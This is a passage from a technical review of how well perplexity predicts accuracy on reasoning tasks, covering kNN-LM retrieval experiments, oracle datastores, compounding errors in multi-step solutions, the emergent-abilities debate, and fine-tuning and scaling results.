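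Wang and colleagues suggest that the losses matter more in writing, where a long text needs many ordinary words in a row. They also found that retrieval became less reliable as the text grew. The retrieved distribution's entropy rose faster than the model's, meaning it became less certain, and the two distributions increasingly disagreed. They think this is probably because the program searches with vectors of the model's own text, which resembles the datastore less and less. However, greater uncertainty does not prove that the retrieved tokens were worse, and the experiment did not separate the effect of searching with the model's own text from the damage to ordinary words.

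### Settings tuned on textbooks and tested on word problems

GPT-2 Small was too weak to write good text with or without retrieval. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, used stronger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tasks with checkable answers. They built two datastores for each model. Wiki contained 610 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and Math 200 million tokens from 3,940 mathematics textbooks.

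For each datastore, they tried three values of λ (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), two values of k and four temperatures, and kept the combination with the lowest perplexity on held-out text of the same kind. They then used those settings unchanged on 22 datasets. The grid did not include λ = 0, so the search could not turn retrieval off.

The results for GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, were as follows:

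| Model | Datastore | Perplexity on math textbooks | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 7.90 | 14.83% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wiki | 8.75 | 12.05% |
| Llama-2-7B | Math | 7.23 | 13.48% |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 5.36 | 45.72% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wiki | 6.03 | 44.28% |
| Llama-3-8B | Math | 5.22 | 45.63% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 5.64 | 36.30% |
| Mistral-7B | Wiki | 6.41 | 36.45% |
| Mistral-7B | Math | 5.59 | 36.60% |

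The Math datastore lowered perplexity for all three models, but only Mistral solved more problems with it, about four more out of 1,319. Geng and colleagues attribute that gain to chance, because retrieval hardly changed the model's predictions under Mistral's settings. Llama-2 solved about 18 fewer problems, which could also be partly chance. The lower perplexity therefore brought no clear gain, but the table does not establish that retrieval from textbooks made the models worse at math.

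Perplexity ranked the two datastores correctly, since for every model Math gave lower perplexity than Wiki on math text and higher accuracy on GSM8K. But it was a misleading guide to whether to use a datastore at all, because retrieval lowered perplexity without improving reasoning.

The other reasoning results are more consistent. Geng and colleagues tested three models and two datastores on eleven datasets that need knowledge, common sense or calculation, for a total of 66 comparisons of a model with and without retrieval. Retrieval lowered the score in 56, raised it in nine and left it unchanged in one. Most of the differences were smaller than one percentage point. The comparisons are not independent, since they share models and datastores, but chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided count.

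Retrieval did better on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or what a news article is about, and Geng and colleagues report improvements on eight of nine. With Wiki, Llama-2's accuracy on customer reviews rose from 74.55% to 76.95%. Llama-3 went from 64.29% to 71.43% on CommitmentBank, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but that is only four more correct answers out of 56. Some scores fell sharply, such as Llama-3's on another test of the same kind, which dropped from 70.76% to 61.37%. In one case, the Math datastore corrected Llama-2's verdict on a film review because the neighbours, which came from textbook passages unrelated to films, happened to be followed by positive words.

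On reasoning questions, the neighbours often suited the sentence being completed but did not answer the question. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the plain model correctly answered Tesco, but the kNN-LM retrieved a passage in which "supermarket giant" came before "Asda" and answered Asda. Another question asked for an actor who had appeared in two television series. The neighbours came from passages about only one of them, and the kNN-LM named an actor from that series' main cast. The search compares contexts by the similarity of their vectors, and the closest match may contain only part of the information needed to answer the question.

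### Tuning on the answers, and adding them to the datastore

Geng and colleagues tested whether a poor choice of λ explained the result. They used a few labelled examples from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. They searched for the λ that gave the correct answers the highest log-probability, starting at λ = 0.5 and trying many values of k and σ. The best λ for both datasets was close to zero, which means almost no retrieval.

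This is a point in favour of perplexity, since maximising the log-probability of the answers is the same as minimising their perplexity. Tuning for perplexity on these answers would have turned retrieval off, and accuracy on both datasets was better without it. The original search failed partly because it measured perplexity on encyclopedia articles and textbooks, where retrieval finds near-copies of the text, instead of on answers to the questions.

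They then tested whether the search was failing to find the right passages. They built datastores that contained the test questions with their answers, so the correct answer was always among the neighbours. This is called an oracle test because the method receives information it could never have in practice.

| Dataset | Perplexity without retrieval | Perplexity with the oracle | Score without retrieval | Score with the oracle |
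|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80 | 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14 | 49.85 |

On all three datasets, a very large fall in perplexity on the answers came with many more correct answers, but the size of the improvement differed widely. HotpotQA ended with the lowest perplexity of the three but about half the score of OpenBookQA. Even with the answer in the datastore, the model scored under 50 on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

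The way the tests are scored probably explains much of the difference. A perplexity of 9 means that the correct tokens have a typical probability of about 0.11. That is enough on a multiple-choice test if the supplied wrong answers have much lower probabilities. When the model has to write the answer itself, another token will often be more probable than one with a probability of 0.11.

A small λ can produce this pattern by itself. If λ is 0.1 and the retrieved distribution gives the correct token a probability of 1, the token's final probability is at least 0.1 and its perplexity at most 10, however low a probability the model gave it. Perplexity can fall from 158 to below 10 while the model still ranks a different token first.

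### Adaptive weights and closer matches

One objection to these results is that a fixed λ is too crude, and that the model should rely on retrieval only when the neighbours are good. Drozdov and colleagues built a method that varies λ. They sorted the contexts in their validation text by how similar the closest neighbour was, divided them into 32 equal groups and chose a separate λ for each group, so that the model relies more on retrieval when it finds a close match.

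| Method | Test perplexity on WikiText-103 | Same, without long shared phrases in the datastore | Test perplexity on books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 18.65 | 18.65 | 50.95 |
| kNN-LM with one λ | 16.12 | 18.05 | 43.93 |
| kNN-LM with adaptive λ | 15.50 | 18.03 | 43.58 |

Adaptive λ helped on Wikipedia but barely helped on books. Much of the gain on Wikipedia came from wording that its articles repeat, as the middle column shows. When Drozdov and colleagues removed every passage that shared a phrase of eight or more words with the evaluation text, about three quarters of the gain from ordinary kNN-LM disappeared, and adaptive λ added almost nothing. A close match in wording is less useful for a new math problem, which needs a calculation that may not appear anywhere in the datastore.

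*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) also found that the benefit of retrieval depends on the text. Retrieval lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the standard version of WikiText-103, but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on a version with a different split, whose test text contained many rare tokens.

Drozdov and colleagues measured only perplexity, so their results do not show whether adaptive λ would help models solve more problems. It might reduce the damage on reasoning tasks by switching retrieval off when the neighbours are poor. But the Asda mistake came from a passage that closely matched the question's wording, and a rule based on similarity would have given it more weight. Geng and colleagues think better retrieval would help, and the oracle results partly support them, since the scores rose a great deal.

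### Results from 2025 and 2026

The main studies above date from 2022 to 2024, and all used small models. More recent work has used larger datastores, datastores that match the task more closely, and memories that replace the search with a trained network.

Cao and colleagues compared several ways of adapting GPT-2 to Wikipedia text. One was their own method, Memory Decoder, a small network trained to imitate the retrieved distributions so that it needs no search at inference. They also measured accuracy on nine classification tasks similar to those where Geng and colleagues saw gains.

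| Method | Perplexity on WikiText-103 (GPT-2 XL) | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 14.39 | 67.45% |
| kNN-LM | 11.30 | 67.24% |
| Memory Decoder | 10.93 | 69.79% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 10.67 | 67.28% |
| Further training of all weights | 10.16 | 60.84% |

Retrieval lowered perplexity by about a fifth but did not change accuracy. The method with the lowest perplexity had by far the lowest accuracy, because training on Wikipedia made the model lose the ability to do some of the tasks.

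Wei and colleagues tested a datastore built from all of English Wikipedia, which answers the objection that earlier datastores were too small. On five question-answering benchmarks, kNN-LM raised the average score from 32.81 to 33.16 for Llama-2-7B and from 32.12 to 32.57 for Mistral-7B. The gains came mostly from questions about single facts. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, the score fell by 0.06 for Llama-2-7B and rose by 0.24 for Mistral-7B. Wei and colleagues measured perplexity only on GPT-2 models, so their perplexity and question-answering results cannot be compared directly.

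Han and colleagues measured exact-match accuracy and the perplexity of the reference answers on the same 38,627 questions, using Mistral-7B. They included a different form of retrieval, in which a keyword search called BM25 finds relevant passages and the model reads them before the question. Wei and colleagues' MLP Memory is a network that imitates the retrieved distributions. Han and colleagues' ResMem learns a correction to the model's own predictions. Han and colleagues chose the weight of each memory by exact match on validation questions.

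| Method | Single-fact questions: perplexity | Exact match | Rare subjects: perplexity | Exact match | Two-step questions: perplexity | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 11.11 | 29.97% | 11.96 | 22.01% | 6.27 | 17.64% |
| BM25 passages | 10.02 | 24.54% | 12.29 | 22.65% | 5.88 | 18.51% |
| MLP Memory | 10.43 | 30.40% | 11.07 | 22.38% | 6.02 | 18.30% |
| ResMem | 9.77 | 30.61% | 10.99 | 22.85% | 5.75 | 19.03% |

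With BM25 passages, perplexity and accuracy improved or worsened together in only one of the three groups. On single-fact questions, perplexity improved by about 10% while exact match fell by more than five points. On questions about rare subjects, accuracy improved while perplexity got worse. For the two trained memories, lower perplexity always came with higher accuracy, but accuracy was only 0.43 points higher at a perplexity of 10.43 than at 11.11.

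They also found that, with a λ of 0.3, MLP Memory corrected 633 wrong answers but made 482 right ones wrong, a net gain of 0.39 percentage points. They attribute this to the shape of the retrieved distributions that MLP Memory learned from. In 87% of positions, a single token held at least 95% of the retrieved probability, compared with 22% of positions in the model's own predictions. A distribution this concentrated can change the model's choice even when the model was right.

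The best result for retrieval on math comes from *Rethinking Reasoning in LLMs* (Mamidala, Chhabra and Mali, 2025), which tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with a variant of kNN-LM. The variant links stored entries so that the search can follow a passage from one token to the next. On GSM8K, the model's perplexity was 4.10 with a Wikipedia datastore, 3.64 with a general math collection and 2.78 with worked solutions from GSM8K's own training set. Accuracy improved in the same order. The Wikipedia datastore did not improve on the plain model's 48.75%, but the training solutions raised accuracy to 50.49%.

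Here perplexity on the task's own solutions ranked the datastores correctly, as perplexity on textbooks did in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. However, Mamidala and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings for each task and reported the best, so part of the 1.74-point gain, which is about 23 problems, may be due to chance.

Some researchers now report both kinds of perplexity alongside accuracy. *The COUNT* (2026) adds a memory of up to 797 gigabytes of phrase counts to small models. It reports loss on general text, loss on the reference answers of 74 tasks, and accuracy on 41 multiple-choice tests. It uses the loss on answers as its main measure of task performance because accuracy is noisier in small models.

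None of the experiments that measured accuracy used a base model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of 2026. The reductions in perplexity also seem to shrink as models improve. Cao and colleagues found that kNN-LM cut perplexity by 37% for the smallest GPT-2 and 21% for the largest. Geng and colleagues found that the Math datastore cut it by 8% for Llama-2-7B and 3% for the newer Llama-3-8B.

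## Scoring a given solution and writing one are different tasks

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a solution it is given, while exact match checks a solution the model writes itself. The model that best predicts given solutions may not solve the most problems, because a problem can have many correct solutions, a model writing its own has to continue from its earlier steps, and its answer is usually right only if every step is.

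### Many right solutions, one reference

Let $x$ be a problem, $a$ its correct answer and $s$ a complete solution. If the model samples its solution token by token, its chance of reaching the correct answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s\,:\,\text{answer}(s)=a} p(s \mid x)$$

The probability that a model answers correctly is the sum of the probabilities it assigns to each solution that ends in the correct answer. Perplexity uses only one of these probabilities, the one for the reference solution.

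Suppose a reference solution has 30 tokens. For 10 of them, several words would work equally well. The other 20 belong to the calculation, where only one token is correct at each position. Model A writes in the style of the reference, while model B tends to use other words but calculates more accurately.

| | Probability of each wording token in the reference | Probability of each calculation token | Perplexity on the reference | Chance of a right answer |
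|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 12% |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.75 | 54% |

At each wording position, the probabilities of all the acceptable words add up to 1, so the choice among them doesn't affect the chance of a right answer. That chance is the probability of a correct calculation token raised to the power of twenty. Model B solves more than half of such problems, although its chance of writing the exact reference solution is about one in 18 million.

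The reference's share of the sum is even smaller for longer solutions. At a perplexity of 1.4, a solution of 100 tokens has a probability of about two in a quadrillion. A model that solves half its problems therefore almost always does so with solutions other than the reference. Perplexity on the reference is still informative, because other correct solutions contain many of the same calculations, but it is also lower for a model that shares the reference's phrasing. This may partly explain why a datastore of GSM8K's own training solutions lowered a kNN-LM's perplexity much more than it raised its accuracy.

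Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, use perplexity on the reference solution to measure how far a model is from writing that particular solution, and they measure correctness separately. In one of their problems, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. The reference divides 48 by 2 to get 24 and adds 48 to get 72. One model solution begins by restating that Natalia sold half as many clips in May, then reaches 72. Another doubles 48 by mistake and ends at 144. Both solutions illustrate high perplexity on the reference, but only the first is correct.

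The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, varying the learning rate, the length of training and the amount of data. Several of the resulting models solved nearly all the training problems but differed widely on the test problems. To separate skill from memorising, the researchers counted a training problem as memorised once the model's perplexity on its reference solution fell below a threshold. They then scored each training problem by the model's current accuracy on it or its best accuracy before memorising it, whichever was lower. The average of these scores explained 88% to 97% of the variation in test accuracy, depending on the model and dataset.

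They chose the threshold that best fit test accuracy, but a value found using only one to three training runs worked for the others. A second experiment supports their interpretation of low perplexity. When they made the model start its answer with "First" or "We know that", its accuracy on the training problems dropped sharply. The drop was largest on problems the model had rarely solved before memorising them.

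In this work, a very low perplexity is a reason to discount a right answer, because the model may have memorised the solution. This applies only to solutions the model has trained on. A model can also be far from the reference solution and still be right, and this holds for held-out problems too.

### Continuing from a mistake

Under teacher forcing, a model's early mistake does not affect its later predictions. In the problem about Beth's cookies, the reference solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, which makes 96 cookies, or 6 each for 16 people. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the correct first result, 8, and 0.6 to 6, the result of wrongly adding 4 and 2. Suppose it also has a 0.95 probability of doing each later calculation correctly from whatever numbers come before it.

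When the model is given the reference solution, it reads the 8 and predicts the next two results well. Its perplexity on the three numbers is 1.40, and its first choice is right for two of them. When it writes its own solution by greedy decoding, it gets 6 dozen, then 72 cookies, then 4.5 cookies each. All three numbers are wrong, although the second and third are calculated correctly from the first. A setting that raises both 0.95 probabilities to 0.99 would lower the perplexity to 1.37, but the model's own answer would still be 4.5.

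A mistake can also make further mistakes more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this. If $\bar{q}$ is the chance of failing at a step when every earlier step is correct, and $c$ measures how much earlier errors raise that chance, the chance of failing at step $t$ is about

$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar{q}$ at 1% and $c$ at 0.05, the chance of failing at step 50 is about 11%, and the model averages 2.1 mistakes over the 50 steps. If earlier errors had no effect, it would average 0.5. Perplexity on a reference solution reflects only the 1%. The formula is an approximation, and the paper does not fit $c$ to data.

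*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers edited the record of a long task to vary how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the lower the model's accuracy at turn 100. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved each problem in a set of spatial puzzles with and without wrong answers already in the conversation, using 50 attempts per problem. If solving a problem took the same ability in both conditions, the rank correlation between the two success rates across problems would be close to 1. It was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

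Compounding matters less for exact match than these experiments may suggest. If a problem allows no recovery, the first mistake already makes the answer wrong, and later ones change nothing. When recovery is possible, the result depends on whether the model can notice a mistake and correct it. Reference solutions contain no mistakes, so perplexity on them does not measure this ability. This ability seems to matter for models trained to reason at length. In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found more self-checking and self-correction in the right solutions of QwQ-32B, one such model, than in its wrong ones.

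### Exact match multiplies the steps

Suppose a solution has $n$ steps, and the model completes each with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole solution right with probability $p^n$. If each step is a single token, $p$ is one divided by the perplexity. Here are two small improvements over 50 steps:

| Success per step | Fall in log-perplexity | Right answers over 50 steps | Extra right answers per 100 problems |
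|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.022 | 0.5% → 1.5% | 1 |
| 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.010 | 36% → 61% | 24 |

The first change lowers log-perplexity by twice as much as the second, but someone tuning a model with 100 validation problems would hardly notice its effect on accuracy, while the second change's effect would be obvious.

Under this formula, lower perplexity always means higher accuracy, so the formula can explain why accuracy seems not to move, but not why it falls. When problems differ in difficulty, a setting with lower perplexity can have lower accuracy. Suppose one setting completes each step with probability 0.96 on every problem, and another with probability 0.99 on half the problems and 0.92 on the rest. The first has the lower log-perplexity, 0.041 compared with 0.047, but it solves 13% of the problems and the second solves 31%. Accuracy is the average, over all problems, of the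 product of each problem's step probabilities, so a few problems with very reliable steps can contribute most of it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used the same arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain reports of "emergent" abilities, which small models seemed to lack completely and larger ones suddenly had. They proposed that the models were improving smoothly and that the metric made the improvement look sudden. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, converted the loss into the probability of a correct token, and raised that probability to the power of the answer's length. The resulting curve stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

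"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would need changing, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. The paper also examined emergent abilities previously reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, and found that more than 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

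*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which made the original claim, addressed part of this objection in advance. It includes three tasks on which the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit for overlapping text. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and French-English translation among the exceptions of this type.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied with a larger experiment, training more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text. Accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU rose above the level of guessing only after the loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, they repeated the analysis with two smooth metrics, the probability of the right choice and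 the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both began to improve near the same threshold, although the Brier score also fell somewhat before it. They did not repeat the analysis on GSM8K, where the model writes its answer and multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right should matter most.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during a single training run. It is still true that a small gain per step can be real without changing the exact-match score, and this is the most useful part of the argument for someone choosing between two settings of the same model.

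The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is weaker, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is not true. Later work disagrees about whether it makes the formula's accuracy estimates too high or too low. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that accuracy falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts, because errors matter mainly in the roughly 5% to 10% of tokens that depend on distant context. If each of 500 tokens had a 1% chance of ruining the answer, the model would be right 0.7% of the time, compared with 78% if only 25 of them could ruin it.

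*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite pattern on repetitive tasks with one correct output. Accuracy was almost perfect on short sequences, then fell to zero around a certain length, a steeper drop than independent errors at a constant rate would produce. Both results may hold, since every token matters in such a task, while many tokens in a worked math solution could change without making the answer wrong. In either case, the exponent should be the number of decisions that can ruin the answer, which is usually much smaller than the number of tokens.

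### Four models reading the same reasoning

One direct way to test whether perplexity reflects problem-solving ability is to have models of very different ability score the same solutions. One experiment in *Landscape of Thoughts* did this with four instruction-tuned Llama models. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote step-by-step solutions to problems from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, and all four models scored them.

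The paper argues from the result that perplexities are comparable across the Llama models, since they all fell between 1.4 and 2.0. It does not compare them with how many problems each model solves, so the table adds that comparison. The table includes both sets of AQuA accuracies that the paper reports for these models with step-by-step prompting, because the two sets differ.

| Model size | Perplexity on correct solutions | Perplexity on wrong solutions | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set |
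|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.68 | 1.96 | 15.8% | 26% |
| 3B | 1.72 | 1.69 | 42.0% | 46% |
| 8B | 1.61 | 1.49 | 53.2% | 60% |
| 70B | 1.56 | 1.42 | 84.4% | 72% |

The smallest model did about as well as guessing on these five-option questions, but it predicted the correct solutions slightly better than the 3B model did and nearly as well as the 8B model. Most tokens in a solution are routine, so the ability to find the steps has little effect on the average across tokens.

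The range is narrow partly because the scale is logarithmic and per token. Log-perplexity on correct solutions fell by 0.074 per token between the 1B and 70B models, which makes the same 400-token solution trillions of times more probable under the 70B model. The small differences may therefore be meaningful, but a tuner would need precise measurements to use them, and would still rank the 1B and 3B models in the wrong order.

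Three of the four models also assigned lower perplexity to the wrong solutions than to the correct ones. The 70B model wrote all of them, which gives it an advantage in scoring, and the wrong solutions probably come from different questions, so the two columns are not a controlled comparison. When the models scored their own solutions, perplexity did fall clearly with model size as accuracy rose, but measuring this requires each model to write the solutions first.

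### What fine-tuning does to the two measures

Fine-tuning changes what a model writes, so it can improve the model's answers while raising its perplexity on a fixed reference text. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, and tracked its perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Perplexity rose during training, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the quality of the model's responses rose too. Because they had no automatic measure they trusted, they chose among saved versions of the model by hand, using 50 prompts.

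The evidence for that reversal is narrower than its reputation suggests. The quality scores were ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness, from 1 to 6, on prompts with no single right answer. The result still fits the older GSM8K experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, where test loss and accuracy rose together. Both teams trained for many passes over the same data, which tends to make a model overconfident.

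Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, tested the relationship on a much larger scale and with checkable answers. They trained more than 100 models from scratch, with one or four billion parameters, in up to four stages: training on educational web pages, further training on mathematical text, supervised fine-tuning on worked math problems, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They then plotted the validation perplexity of each model that had completed fine-tuning, with or without reinforcement learning, against its accuracy on problems in math, code, logic, tables and common sense, and found correlations close to zero. Scores that an eight-billion-parameter reward model gave to the models' written solutions tracked accuracy much better, with correlations of about 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks among the variants of one model.

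The meaning of the near-zero result depends on the validation text, which Qi and colleagues describe only as "the validation set (disjoint from the training set)". It may be held-out math solutions. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Math-Instruct, wrote the solutions for fine-tuning, so perplexity on such text would partly measure how closely a model imitates Qwen's style. The validation set may instead be ordinary web text, which seems more likely because Qi and colleagues discuss the result under language modelling, their term for next-token prediction. If so, the result shows that perplexity on web text is a poor guide to how well a model solves math problems after fine-tuning, and it leaves open whether perplexity on math solutions would be a better guide.

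Qi and colleagues explain the result by miscalibration after fine-tuning, which is plausible given the trade-off between confidence and accuracy that Veličković and colleagues worked out. But the evidence Qi and colleagues give for miscalibration is the same missing correlation that it is meant to explain. A direct test would be to fit one temperature to each model, as in the calibration experiments described earlier, and see whether perplexity then tracks accuracy. If it still did not, differences in style would be the more likely cause.

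Their own results on reinforcement learning suggest that style and variety matter as well as confidence. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem. As reinforcement learning continued past about four passes over the data, fewer problems had at least one correct solution, but among those that did, a larger share of the 16 was correct. The model was putting more of its probability on fewer solutions, so any other correct solution, including one in the style of a textbook, would probably become less likely.

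*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sampled 16 solutions per problem and tracked their perplexity during reinforcement learning. The solutions the model had written before training rose in perplexity as training went on, whether they were right or wrong. The solutions it wrote during training had lower and lower perplexity under the original model, so it was concentrating on a subset of what it could already write. Someone tuning the model who had saved the correct solutions from before training as reference text would have seen perplexity get worse, even on problems where the model was improving.

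Reinforcement learning can also close the gap between continuing a correct answer and producing one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a model that wrote the correct answer to a counting task about 78% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. After about 127 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only exact matches, it was correct every time. The guide warns beginners that training software reports token accuracy under teacher forcing, which tends to look high and is often well above the accuracy of complete answers.

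An inference-time method does not change the weights, so it is unlikely to move a model as far from a reference text as training can. It can still shift probability between wordings and change the model's confidence. The difference between scoring a solution and writing one matters more when choosing the base model. A method tuned on perplexity is at a disadvantage if the model has already gone through reinforcement learning, because the reference text may be unlike anything the model now writes.

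### Short human solutions and long machine reasoning

Models trained to reason at length often write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, trying approaches, checking results and backtracking. A GSM8K reference solution has two to eight steps, with no failed attempts, checks or backtracking. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models that Roster of Experts failed to improve on MultiArith, is one of these reasoning models.

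If a program places the short solution straight after the problem, it scores text that the model would almost never write in that position. Suppose the model opens its own reasoning there with a probability of 0.99. The first token of the reference solution then has a probability of at most 0.01, which adds at least 4.6 to the total loss, or 0.046 to the log-perplexity of a 100-token solution. A setting that doubled the first token's probability would lower log-perplexity by 0.007 without improving the model's mathematics. Perplexity on the remaining tokens still reflects whether the model can do the arithmetic when given the correct earlier steps, but not whether it can plan a solution, find its own mistakes or know when to stop.

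One remedy is to let the model write its reasoning first and then score the reference. *OPERA* (2026) does this for open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer. A model wrote eight reasoning traces for each of 50 prompts, and *OPERA* computed the probability of the same expert-written response after each trace. It reports a high correlation between these probabilities and quality scores from GPT-4o. Because the traces being compared share a prompt and reference, differences in style between the reference and the model largely cancel out. However, the judge was another language model and the tasks were not reasoning problems, so the result is only indirect evidence about math.

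For a problem with a checkable answer, the same approach can score just the answer. Let $z$ be the reasoning that the model samples. The chance of a right answer is the average, over all such reasoning, of the probability the model then gives to the correct answer:

$$P(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,P(a \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

Expected accuracy sums the probabilities of all right solutions, so it doesn't favour one reference solution. Perplexity averages the logarithms of the right answer's probability across attempts, so the lowest probabilities affect it most. Suppose the model reasons through a problem ten times. After seven of the attempts it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and after the other three 0.001. Its expected accuracy is 69% and its perplexity on the answer is 8.0. If a new setting raises the three low probabilities to 0.05, perplexity falls to 2.5 but expected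 accuracy rises only to 71%. If the model then picks its most probable answer, it is right seven times out of ten under both settings.

Averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms avoids this problem, but the model must still write out all its reasoning before the program can score anything. By then the program has used the compute that perplexity was supposed to save, and it could check the answers instead.

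## When perplexity and accuracy move together

Larger models and models trained on more text usually predict text better and answer more questions correctly. Perplexity is a good guide to accuracy when the models learned from the same data, differ a lot in quality, and have their perplexity measured on text similar to the task. It is a poorer guide when any of these conditions is not met.

### Larger models trained on the same text

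Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three large text collections. They measured each model's log-perplexity on held-out web pages and its average error rate on 17 tasks, including commonsense questions and reading comprehension. Among models trained on the same collection, the error rate fell smoothly with perplexity, and they fitted this formula:

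$$\text{error} = \epsilon - k \cdot \text{perplexity}^{-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a very poor model, and $k$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the results. Accuracy is a fixed floor, $1-\epsilon$, plus a part that grows as perplexity falls. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and a model scores 30 points above the floor. Lowering its log-perplexity by 0.1 multiplies those 30 points by 1.105, a gain of about 3 points. Lowering it by 0.01 gains only 0.3 points, or about four problems on GSM8K's test set of 1,319.

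The calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues, which raises the probability of a correct token to the power of the answer's length, is a special case of this formula. In it, $\epsilon$ and $k$ are 1 and $\gamma$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Gadre and colleagues instead fitted all three constants.

They then used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took 20 times as much compute to train. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate.

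| Task | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

The predictions are far better for the average than for single tasks, so the errors on different tasks must largely cancel out. Perplexity is therefore a much weaker guide to any one benchmark than the averages suggest. The 0.05% prediction error was also partly luck, since it grew to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. On all 17 tasks, a small model already beat guessing by at least ten points, and none of the tasks were math word problems.

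Du and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, using answers that the models generated. They saved copies of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, throughout training on the same text. The rank correlation between training loss and accuracy was −0.975, close to a perfect −1. All three sizes followed the same curve, so a small model and a large one with the same loss solved about the same share of problems. On six other tasks, values read from the published charts of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, also mostly followed a single curve.

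This is the best evidence that perplexity can predict the accuracy of generated math answers. But the copies come from whole training runs, over which a model improves greatly, so the high correlation doesn't show whether loss could rank two copies by accuracy when their losses are nearly the same.

### Different training text, different curves

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what affects the relation between loss on general text and loss on tasks. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models and changed one feature of training at a time. Replacing the training text changed the relation substantially, so two models with the same perplexity on web pages could perform differently on the tasks. Even removing duplicate documents changed it slightly. The model's size, optimiser settings, vocabulary and architecture (a transformer or Mamba, which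 has no attention layers) had little effect.

They measured task performance as the loss on the correct answer to each question, averaged over nine multiple-choice tests. One Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the usual smooth curve. So perplexity on general text predicted perplexity on the answers even where accuracy did not improve.

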